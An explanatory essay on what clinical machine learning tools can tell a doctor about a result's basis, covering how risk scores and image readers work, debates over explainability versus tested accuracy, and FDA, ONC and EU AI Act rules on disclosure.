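# Explaining a Machine Learning Result to a Patient: What Clinical AI Must Let a Doctor Understand

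## What a machine learning result is in the clinic, and what its basis can mean

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Older programs apply rules that people wrote, such as a warning when two prescribed drugs interact. Newer ones often use machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules from the records of past patients. Doctors use the results when they read scans, estimate risks or decide whom to send for a test. The patient may want to know what a result is based on.

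In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) describes a case in which software flags a nodule on a lung CT scan and assigns it an 87% probability of being malignant. The patient asks her radiologist why the computer thinks it is cancer. The radiologist has only the percentage and a heat map (also called a saliency map), a coloured overlay marking the regions that, by one method's estimate, influenced the output most. She can repeat the conclusion, but she has little she can use to explain it. This is partly because of how the software works and partly because "what is this based on?" can mean at least four different things.

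### From past cases to a score

Training starts with patients whose outcome is already known. For a bowel cancer model, developers collect old records and look up which of those patients later had the disease. That answer is the label. From each record they take the features, which are the inputs the model will use, such as age or haemoglobin (the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen). Then they choose a form for the calculation, with adjustable numbers in it called parameters. A very simple form is a weighted sum:

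score = w₀ + w₁ × age + w₂ × haemoglobin + w₃ × platelets

The computer starts with arbitrary weights, calculates a score for every past patient, measures how far the scores are from the true outcomes, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The developers then freeze the weights and test the model on patients whose records were not used in training. Nobody has to build medical knowledge into the weights, so they can reflect anything that predicts the outcome in the training records, whether or not it has anything to do with the disease.

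The result is a number whose meaning differs from product to product. *Performance analysis of a machine learning flagging system* (Kinar, Akiva and colleagues, 2017) tested a bowel cancer score called MeScore on 112,584 members of an Israeli health plan aged 50 to 75. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes MeScore. It uses a person's age, sex and all the values in present and past blood counts to give a score from 1 to 100. Of the 1,094 people with the highest scores, 23 (2.1%) were diagnosed with bowel cancer in the following calendar year, so a score of 99 does not mean a 99% chance of cancer.

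Somebody has to set a threshold to turn a score into an action. Kinar and colleagues tried two. Flagging the top 3% of scores picked out 3,337 people, including 33 of the 133 diagnosed with cancer that year. Flagging only the top 1% picked out 1,094 people, including 23 of the 133. The stricter threshold flags over 2,200 fewer people but misses ten more cancers. Data alone cannot settle which is better, because that depends on how one weighs a needless colonoscopy against a late diagnosis. So when a patient asks why the software flagged her, part of the answer is a choice that people made, probably long before her doctor saw the result.

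Anyone who can read the four weights in the sum above can see why a patient scored high. MeScore is harder to understand because it combines many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features. An image-reading network can have millions of parameters. An engineer with access to the network could print every multiplication that led to the 87%, but no line of the printout would correspond to "the edge of the nodule is ragged". Training adjusts all the parameters together to reduce the error, and nothing in that process makes any one parameter represent something a doctor could name. This is why, as Ankolekar notes, even the developers of the most accurate models cannot fully trace how the models produce an output.

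### Three kinds of system

Like MeScore, risk scores from patient records use a table of features, and they are common in American hospitals. In an official brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI here includes older statistical methods as well as machine learning, and predictions of missed appointments as well as of illness. The share was 86% among hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% among independent ones.

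An image reader analyses the pixels of a scan or photograph, and nobody specifies the features in advance. It is usually a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over the picture and combines their responses layer by layer into a score, sometimes with a mark on the suspicious spot. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by the US Food and Drug Administration up to the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from the last three years. The count includes new versions of existing products, and an authorisation does not show that any hospital uses the device.

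Language models take in text and produce text. Their developers train them on very large collections of writing to predict the next fragment of a word, then train them further to follow instructions. A doctor can paste in a case history and ask for possible diagnoses. The model uses no fixed list of features and often gives no score. If the doctor asks for reasons, it generates a fluent paragraph of them by the same fragment-by-fragment process. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reported a survey in which 31.5% of hospitals already had generative AI, which includes language models, in their record system.

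Doctors' own accounts suggest that they use AI much more for paperwork and reading than for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which ran in January and February, 72% of US physicians said they used at least one AI application in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024, while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12%.

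### Four things "the basis" can mean

A doctor who asks what a tool's results are based on may receive a trial report. This is validation evidence, a measured record of how often the tool is right and in which patients. Some of the best comes from mammography, where the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. In the AI arm, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the images that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false positives. A radiologist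 can reasonably rely on these results, but they don't explain why a particular woman's mammogram scored 10.

Not every hospital has such evidence about its own patients. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had checked accuracy for at least some of their models, and 71% had done so for most or all of them.

Model logic is how a model generally turns inputs into an output. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known example from a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk of complications. These patients did better because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. The model did not account for the treatment, so it got the effect of asthma on risk backwards. A doctor who learns of this rule knows something true about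 the model, but she still does not know how often the model is right or whether asthma changed her patient's predicted risk.

The radiologist with the lung scan instead has a case-level explanation, which is an account of what led the model to its output for one patient. Her explanation is a heat map, and it is limited. Ankolekar points out that a heat map shows which regions influenced the output most, but not what the model detected in them. A bright patch over the nodule could mean that the model responded to the nodule's ragged edge, its size, or a flaw in the image. The patch also doesn't show how many nodules with a score of 87% turn out to be malignant.

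Clinical reasons are the medical facts and knowledge that would support the decision with or without a model. For example, low haemoglobin and raised platelets are both associated with a higher risk of bowel cancer (Virdee, Birks and colleagues, 2026, *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)*). A family doctor who sees a patient's haemoglobin falling can have good grounds for further tests without a risk score. If she does have a score, she cannot tell from these facts how the software arrived at it, so presenting them to the patient as the reasons for the score would be a guess.

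People often confuse these four in conversation. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) draws on earlier interviews in which Tonekaboni and colleagues asked clinicians what they wanted from such tools. The clinicians wanted to know which variables led to a result, which is a case-level explanation. One intensive care clinician "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are", which is model logic. The clinicians also saw a certainty score as a kind of explanation, although it belongs with the evidence on how far to trust the tool.

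The technical vocabulary does not help much because researchers use the same terms differently. Bakumenko and colleagues use "interpretability" for a person's grasp of what caused a single decision. Padmanabhan and colleagues use it for the behaviour of the model as a whole and reserve "explainability" for single decisions. European law gives patients some claim to a meaningful explanation but, on Ankolekar's reading, does not specify what one requires.

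### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

Inherently interpretable models are simple enough in form that a person can read the actual calculation. Padmanabhan and colleagues list linear and logistic regression, decision trees and rule-based models as examples, and compare them to the clinical scoring systems that doctors already use. A doctor can follow the patient's own values through the sum or down the tree to get both the model logic and the case-level explanation. The model must also be small, because a person who can read one tree with four questions cannot read several hundred trees whose answers a program adds together. Ankolekar warns that a demand for transparency can push developers towards models with somewhat lower diagnostic accuracy.

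For an opaque model, the alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. For risk scores, this is commonly feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output, usually by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes. Heat maps do something similar for images. Because the explanation comes from a separate calculation, it can be wrong about how the model reached its output. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model did, and an explanation with low faithfulness can still sound plausible.

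Bakumenko and colleagues describe ways to check whether an explanation describes the model. Removing or masking a feature that the explanation ranks as highly important should change the prediction substantially. Altering the model's parameters should change the explanation, because an explanation that stays the same cannot be describing that model.

A faithful explanation is not always a medically good one. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite work by Zech and colleagues (2018) on a model for detecting pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays rather than on signs of disease. A faithful heat map for that model would highlight the mark. The doctor would learn nothing to tell the patient about the patient's lungs, but would have good reason to distrust the result, whereas an unfaithful map that highlighted the lung would have reassured the doctor.

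### The patient in the worked example

The numbers in later sections are for an invented patient, a 62-year-old woman. A model for bowel cancer scores her record. It starts from a risk of 1%, estimates hers at 20%, and flags her for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Her doctor has to tell her the result, and she asks what the 20% is based on.

Real patients have been in her situation. Geisinger (2022), a health system in Pennsylvania, ran an algorithm over the records of 25,610 patients who were overdue for bowel cancer screening, using their age, sex and a recent blood count. A nurse then called those at highest risk, told them so and offered to book a colonoscopy. *Cancer Screening Outreach Guided by Machine Learning*, a study of the same programme, gives a cancer rate of 6.42% among flagged patients and 0.84% among the rest.

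The invented patient's 20% risk is a round number, and it is high for a tool that works from blood counts. Virdee and colleagues tested their bowel cancer models, which use age and the trend in three blood values, on the records of more than 3.5 million women in England. The highest two-year risk predicted for any of these women was 9.9%.

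## Deciding how much explanation a medical decision needs

A doctor using a model's output has to decide how much of its basis she needs to know before she acts. Writers on medical ethics disagree about whether she needs the model's reasons at all. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus and no trend over time. They describe two camps. One follows the philosopher Alex London, who argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation. The other follows Luciano Floridi, who would make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice.

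### Tested accuracy as grounds for using a tool

London's first premise is that doctors often use a treatment because trials show it works, without knowing why it does. Bjerring and Busch disagree with him in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, but they quote his claim that opaque decisions "are commonplace in medicine". Paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery all help patients, though nobody fully understands how.

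London's second premise is that careful testing is often a better guide than theory. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would prevent recurrence. Trials later showed that patients survived just as long after smaller operations. The third premise is that a hospital can test an opaque model in the same way, by counting how often it is right. The last is that a less accurate tool harms people, because it misses disease or leads to needless tests for healthy patients. He concludes that doctors should choose tools by their tested accuracy and should not give up accuracy to get an explanation.

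How often they would have to give it up is uncertain. Blackman and Veerapen offer a short mathematical argument that explanation has a cost. Let A be all the possible models for a task, and E the smaller set of models that people can understand. Then:

best accuracy in E ≤ best accuracy in A

The inequality is true, but its two sides can be equal. Developers also never search all of A, so a hospital cannot use the inequality to judge whether the opaque product it is offered is better than a readable one. Blackman and Veerapen accept that a particular readable model may do better than an opaque one, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that opaque models are generally better.

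Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard object that an accurate tool does not necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors respond to software differently from how they respond to their own judgement or a colleague's. London's argument can accommodate this objection if the trial follows patients whose doctors used the tool, instead of testing the tool's accuracy alone.

The asthma example is harder for London. Critics say that a hospital must be able to inspect a model, or it will miss errors like the rule that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia. London replies that the rule is an error only if someone wants to know how ill patients would be without treatment. The rule correctly predicts what happened to patients under the usual treatment, which is what the records show. But if a hospital confused these two questions, an accuracy test would not reveal the mistake, because the test patients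 with asthma also received the more aggressive care. Somebody has to look at the model's logic, or at least at how the developers chose the label and the data. Whoever approves the tool should do this, as a doctor cannot do it during an appointment.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. For example, staff can believe a chemotherapy dose calculated by software without following the calculation if they have good evidence that the software is reliable. The evidence can come from tests against known answers and real data, checks that the results are not an artefact of the model, the software's record of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

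They also argue that adding a second program to explain the first does not remove the need for such evidence. The second program may be just as opaque, so the doctor needs some reason to trust its explanation.

They conclude, more narrowly than London, that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result but does not settle what she should do about it. Two doctors can accept the same risk estimate and reasonably choose different treatments. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues think that accuracy is enough for everyday decisions about the current patient, and that the best reason to seek a causal explanation is that it could improve the care of future patients.

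### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The comparison is sound on one point, that a trial can show that something works before anyone knows how. Bjerring and Busch dispute even this. They say that a family doctor may not know how a blood test works but some specialist does, whereas nobody can explain a deep neural network's output. When nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can still tell the patient who took part in the trials, how researchers ran them and what the statistics showed. But all of this is validation evidence, which a properly tested model also has. Their objection applies to a model that nobody has tested well, which London would not defend either.

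Drugs and models also differ in more serious ways. Blackman and Veerapen quote Grote, who says that researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over from the trial to ordinary practice, while a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than expert ophthalmologists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

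Chan raises a similar problem about individuals. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient she considered, so she can hold back if the patient's age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. With an opaque model, she does not know which facts the model used. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can likewise compare her patient with the people in the training data. This works for age and ethnicity, because she knows to check them and the developers can publish them. The comparison would not have helped in Thailand, where the relevant factor was the light in the room.

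A model's average can also hide more than a drug's. For example, an image reader might be tested on 1,000 scans, 900 from a new scanner and 100 from an old one, and misread 45 from the new scanner and 40 from the old. The trial report would correctly give its accuracy as 91.5%, but its accuracy for patients on the old scanner would be only 60%. Averages in drug trials hide differences between patients too, but a doctor who prescribes lithium can often see whether it is helping and stop if it is not, while a misread scan may go unnoticed until the disease has advanced.

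Finally, lithium doesn't change from year to year, but developers update software, so a trial of one version is only indirect evidence about the next version.

Because of these differences, a model needs testing in each new setting and after each significant change, with results broken down by patient group and equipment. A drug usually needs much less of this testing once regulators have approved it. The differences do not show that a doctor needs the model's reasons, since a list of influential features would not necessarily have revealed the bad lighting or the old scanner.

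### Whether the patient can share in the decision

Bjerring and Busch's main argument concerns the patient's part in the decision, and it would apply even if the model were more accurate than any doctor. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Other things being equal, a doctor should follow a source that is more accurate, more reliable and better informed than she is, as she would follow a specialist's reading of a scan.
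2. Some AI systems will become such sources, and nobody will be able to explain their individual outputs.
3. A patient can make an informed decision only if the doctor can explain why she recommends what she does.
4. So a doctor who follows such a system cannot offer her patient an informed decision.

In an invented example, a network that draws on hundreds of variables gives a patient called Mary a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer, and her doctor cannot say why her risk is so high. In a second version, the network ranks treatments and puts removal of both breasts well ahead of chemotherapy and hormone treatment, but Mary would much prefer hormone treatment. Her doctor can discuss the side effects and what matters to her, but cannot explain why her preferred option ranks so low.

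Durán and Jongsma argue that the threat to a patient's autonomy comes from a lack of choice rather than from opaque software. Software that offered only the treatment most likely to prolong life would be a problem for a patient who cared more about avoiding suffering, however well its recommendation was explained. They want the software to list several suitable treatments, with the software or the doctor providing information about risks and side effects. The doctor then has to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient, which she can do without explaining the algorithm.

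Blackman and Veerapen argue that a doctor who has other medical knowledge to go on can use it to explain her recommendation. Without that knowledge, they say, she could not judge the model's explanation anyway, and would be relying on how well the model performed in testing whether or not it gave one.

Mary's doctor seems to fall between these two cases. He knows a good deal about breast cancer, but not enough to produce the ranking himself. Suppose the model ranked hormone treatment low because her tumour lacked the receptors that the treatment acts on. He could confirm that in the laboratory report, and Mary would probably change her mind. Suppose instead that the model ranked the treatment low because many past patients had stopped taking their tablets. Mary could reply that she intends to keep taking hers. The ranking should affect her decision differently depending on the reason for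 it, and she could not learn that reason from a list of side effects or an accuracy figure.

So the third premise is plausible when a patient is choosing between treatments and knowing the reason for their ranking could change her choice. It is weaker when every plausible reason would lead to the same next test. Bjerring and Busch themselves call Mary's cases extreme, because in them medical science cannot guess at what the network has found.

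Blackman and Veerapen also argue that medicine already does without explanations of this sort. Doctors diagnose idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and the review cites an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. Doctors also diagnose by exclusion, ruling out the alternatives, and follow clinical guidelines even though about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Patients in these cases are still considered able to give informed consent.

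The examples show that patients can consent without knowing the mechanism of their disease, but they compare less well with an opaque output. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list what she ruled out and which tests she used, so the patient gets an account of their own case. A guideline may rest on weak evidence, but it specifies which patients it covers, so a doctor can see when it doesn't cover hers. Blackman and Veerapen limit their conclusion to tools that a doctor uses alongside other information. They think the arguments from fairness and fundamental rights rule out opaque systems that decide on their own.

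### Whether added explanations supply the missing reasons

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue against relying on software that attaches reasons to an opaque model's outputs. A doctor needs to know whether an output is right for the patient in front of her, and current explanation methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They consider thorough testing, on data from the model's original source and from elsewhere, a more direct way to get the safety and trust that people want from explanations. They therefore caution against requiring explanations for tools in clinical use.

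Babic and colleagues, writing in the same year, think such explanations can do harm. They call the advantage "fool's gold", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. A doctor reads a plausible rationale and wrongly believes she understands the model better, which they call "ersatz understanding".

This objection applies to post-hoc explanations, not to inherently interpretable models. It is stronger for explanations that reassure, because false reassurance may lead a doctor to miss a diagnosis, which is worse than an unnecessary second look. A doctor can therefore use a post-hoc explanation more safely as a reason for doubt than as a reason for confidence.

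Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, proposes as a compromise that hospitals should test an opaque tool on past records and then in a trial in the clinic, and add explanations that help the doctor and patient, even if incomplete. How much explanation to require depends on the stakes. Gerdes thinks test results alone are not enough to support a recommendation to remove both of Mary's breasts.

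Her contrasting example is a real algorithm at Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg University Hospital in Denmark, which scores knee osteoarthritis in patients referred by their family doctors for an MRI scan. Following Danish guidelines, patients without signs of osteoarthritis have the scan straight away, and the others go for further consultation. The radiologist needs to know how the developers trained and tested the algorithm, that someone monitors it, and that it does not account for exceptions such as a broken leg. The patient needs to know that it follows the guidelines and that its performance is certified and monitored, but neither of them needs an explanation of the individual score.

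The knee example is convincing, partly because a radiologist can override the result. The proposal for high-stakes decisions does not fully answer Ghassemi and colleagues' objection, because testing the model does not test the explanation. A partial explanation can be useful in conversation but wrong about the model. If a hospital wants doctors to rely on the explanations, it also has to check that they accurately reflect how the model reaches its results.

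### A rule for choosing

All of these arguments require or assume validation evidence, so a doctor should not act on a tool's output without such evidence for patients like hers. What else she needs depends mainly on what would happen if the output were wrong.

If an independent check would reveal the error before it did much harm, validation evidence and a clinical reason for doing the check are enough. If there is little time, the doctor cannot study a case-level explanation, so the hospital has to examine the model's logic and agree on a response in advance. If the choice depends on the patient's preferences, a case-level explanation can matter a great deal, provided someone has tested its faithfulness. If the harm would be grave and permanent and no check is available, the clinical reasons must justify the decision without the model.

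The 62-year-old woman with a 20% risk of bowel cancer is in the first situation. Colonoscopy is unpleasant and carries a small risk of bleeding or injury, but she has time to think and can refuse, and the examination will show whether she has cancer. Her doctor mainly needs to know whether the 20% is calibrated. If it is, about 20 of every 100 patients with this result have cancer, and the other 80 undergo colonoscopy without having it. The doctor should also look at the patient's blood counts and symptoms for clinical reasons. A list of the features behind the prediction might reveal a mistyped haemoglobin value, but the lack of such a list is no reason to withhold the referral.

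Unlike a high score, a low score does not lead to a colonoscopy that could show it was wrong. At its stricter threshold, MeScore missed most of the cancers. A doctor should still refer a patient whose symptoms would normally lead to a referral, even if the score is low.

Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe they are putting safety first. A blood culture is an independent check, but it usually takes a day or more, and the baby could become gravely ill in that time.

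Ward staff therefore need to know beforehand what share of alerts are correct and how early they come, and to agree on how to respond. When an alert sounds, the doctor examines the baby and can use a short note of which measurements changed to decide where to look first. She can act on less certainty than a permanent decision would require, because she can start antibiotics and stop them if the culture and the baby's condition show no sign of infection.

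Doctors deciding whether to withdraw treatment may need more than evidence that a model's predictions are accurate. Suppose a model gives an intensive care patient a 95% chance of dying. If the doctors then stop treatment and the patient dies, the death appears to confirm the prediction, whether or not the patient could have recovered. The training records may include similar deaths. If doctors withdrew treatment from patients of a certain kind, the model learned that such patients die. The test records could contain the same pattern, so even excellent validation results might not show whether a patient could recover if treatment continued.

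Explaining the prediction for one patient would not fix this, because the explanation could accurately describe what the model had learned from those deaths. The doctors need clinical reasons that would justify stopping treatment without the model, such as repeated examinations, scans and a second specialist's judgement. They also need to consider what the patient would have wanted. The prediction can prompt that review. If the other evidence leaves them undecided, they should continue treatment and reassess, unless the patient has refused treatment.

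## What the law requires the software to show and the doctor to say

Rules on medical products, hospital software and personal data determine what a developer or hospital must disclose about a tool. The law of informed consent determines what a doctor must tell a patient before an examination or treatment. These two bodies of law developed separately, so a tool can comply with every rule on software and still leave the doctor with little to say when a patient asks what a result is based on.

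### When software escapes device regulation in the United States

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It has four criteria, which concern what the developer intends the software to do, and the software has to meet all of them:

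1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, whether about the patient or in general.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

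Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which may require review before sale. Developers need to meet Criterion 4 only to avoid this regulation, so it does not create a general duty to explain results to doctors, let alone to patients. A developer who cannot show the basis of a model's recommendations can still seek authorisation for it as a device.

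FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criteria in other ways.

FDA's 2022 guidance expected software to offer a list of options, according to the law firm Covington (2026). FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington points out that FDA has not defined when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate" or when a decision is "time-critical".

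The bowel cancer model in the worked example might not need FDA oversight. FDA treats a single laboratory result in a patient's record as medical information, but it treats frequent readings from a glucose sensor as a pattern. A model that used the trend in many blood counts would be closer to using a pattern. FDA would not oversee a tool that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same tool would need oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic variants with no established relevance. A bowel cancer risk that leaves the patient time to consider a colonoscopy resembles the version that needs no oversight, so the model's status would depend largely on criterion 4.

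### What the doctor must be able to review

For software to meet criterion 4, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended use, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for. The bowel cancer model's labelling might specify adults over 50 who have no bowel symptoms and are overdue for screening. A doctor could then see that the model is not intended for a 35-year-old with rectal bleeding. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion, whatever its developer discloses, because FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

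The doctor also needs to know which medical information the software takes as input. FDA recommends plain-language instructions on how to obtain each input, why it is relevant and what quality it must have. If the instructions for the bowel cancer model specify a blood count from the past year, for example, a doctor can notice that her patient's last one is three years old.

FDA then recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and tested the algorithm. It should summarise the general approach, such as a review of clinical studies, an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning. This summary only outlines the model's logic. FDA lets developers suit the level of detail to the user, so a developer could probably say that a model combines several hundred decision trees without showing any of them.

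The same description should cover the data, so that the doctor can judge whether they represent her own patients and whether the developers used separate cases to build and test the model. It should also report the results of clinical studies and identify groups of patients in whom the model's performance varies widely or is untested. A doctor would need this validation evidence to discover a weakness like the old scanner's in the earlier example.

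All of this could be the same for every patient, but the output should also give the doctor relevant information about the particular patient and identify any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. FDA adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to this patient helps the doctor, which comes close to asking for a case-level explanation.

In one of FDA's passing examples, the software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease according to practice guidelines. It shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for each treatment and whether any expected information was missing. Because the software applies published medical rules, the clinical reasons and the case-level explanation are the same, so a doctor can check the software by checking the guidelines.

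A model trained on records rarely offers this convenience, and another example mentioned in passing is a better guide. In that example, software suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step count. It compares the patient's activity over time with that of similar people in its database and points out problems such as days with no step count. The bowel cancer model could likewise show the patient's blood counts beside those of other women her age. This would help the doctor judge whether the counts were unusual, but it would not show how much each one added to the 20%.

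### The software that fails after a mammogram

FDA also describes software that would fail criterion 4. It lists follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram, based on her medical record, including the radiologist's latest mammography report. It does not analyse the image, and the decision is not urgent. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and summarised its performance by the cancers that further imaging and biopsy later detected. The labelling describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs. FDA still classes it as a device because of three defects.

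The doctor cannot tell which information the software takes from the record or the radiologist's report. If the software recommends no extra imaging, she does not know whether it used the fact that the patient's mother had breast cancer.

The doctor also knows how many cases the developers used, but not whether the validation cases were independent of the training cases or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, so the software may work less well in women who have it. Without these details, she cannot judge whether the results apply to her patient.

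Finally, the software doesn't show the key variables that influenced its recommendations. FDA seems to expect more here than London does. With better data disclosure, the doctor would know how well the software performs in women like her patient, but not why it recommended an ultrasound for this patient.

FDA bases its conclusion on the three defects "taken together", so the example does not settle whether a developer who disclosed the inputs and the data could leave out the key variables. For an opaque model, the obvious way to supply those variables is a feature attribution. Criterion 4 does not require the developer to test whether the attribution reflects how the model works, so a plausible but inaccurate list could formally satisfy it.

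### Image readers, alerts and language models

Software that analyses a CT scan fails criterion 1, so it is a device however well it explains its results. Criterion 4 therefore does not help the radiologist whose software gave a lung nodule an 87% probability of being malignant. Radiology products make up most of the AI-enabled devices authorised recently, so most of those devices probably never had to meet criterion 4.

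Software that detects sepsis or a stroke and alerts staff is also a device. One reason FDA gives is the shortage of time. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily. FDA contrasts two tools that predict death. One estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant, to help the doctor and patient plan. The other uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate treatment. FDA would oversee the second tool as a device, but it would not oversee the first if that tool met the other criteria.

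It is less clear how the criteria apply to language models. FDA's guidance lists AI and machine learning techniques among the approaches that a developer may have to summarise, so Covington overstates when it describes the guidance as silent on AI. But Covington is right that FDA does not explain how a chatbot for doctors could meet the criteria. A general chatbot has no fixed list of inputs, and its developer could hardly report validation results for every question a doctor might ask. A narrower tool that matches a patient's record to named guidelines would have a better case for meeting the criteria. FDA considers any software that makes its recommendations to patients or their carers to be a device.

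### Source attributes in hospital record systems

Another American rule, HTI-1, gave hospitals a standard description of many predictive tools. It was issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal programme that certifies electronic record systems. Since January 2025, certified systems have had to support 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools.

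*Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces the list, which includes who developed and funded the tool, what its output means, which patients it is for and when not to use it. The developer also had to describe the training data, the steps taken to make the tool fair, any external validation, the measured performance and the plans for monitoring and updates. Most of this is validation evidence. Some of it concerns model logic, such as whether the tool uses race, sex or date of birth, but none of it explains an individual patient's result.

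The rule required access only for "a limited set of identified users", which did not have to include the doctor who sees the patient. It also allowed a record-system developer to mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, including all four on the external validation process. A hospital could therefore receive an entry for every attribute and still learn nothing about how the tool performed elsewhere. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of the tools they supplied, including risks from poor intelligibility.

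ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, ends these requirements on 28 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It still dropped the source attributes and the risk management duty because developers had reported that clinicians made little use of the information.

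TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety.

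That is a good objection. A doctor with a patient in the room will not read 31 attributes, but whoever approves the tool needs most of them, and the doctor depends on that person's work. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

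### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale, as EU device law requires for most diagnostic software.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer, usually the hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. They must also cover, "when appropriate", its performance in specific groups and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that explains its output. A manufacturer could use the phrase "where applicable" to argue that an opaque network has no such ability to describe.

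Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. The staff responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Both articles serve the hospital and its staff, and neither gives the patient a right to information.

Article 86 does give individuals such a right. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Ankolekar presents this as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of medical recommendations, and counts medical device software among the high-risk systems the article covers.

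The text of Article 86 is narrower and covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Medical devices are not on that list. They become high-risk under Article 6(1), which refers to the product laws in Annex I. Annex III does include systems for emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for services such as health care.

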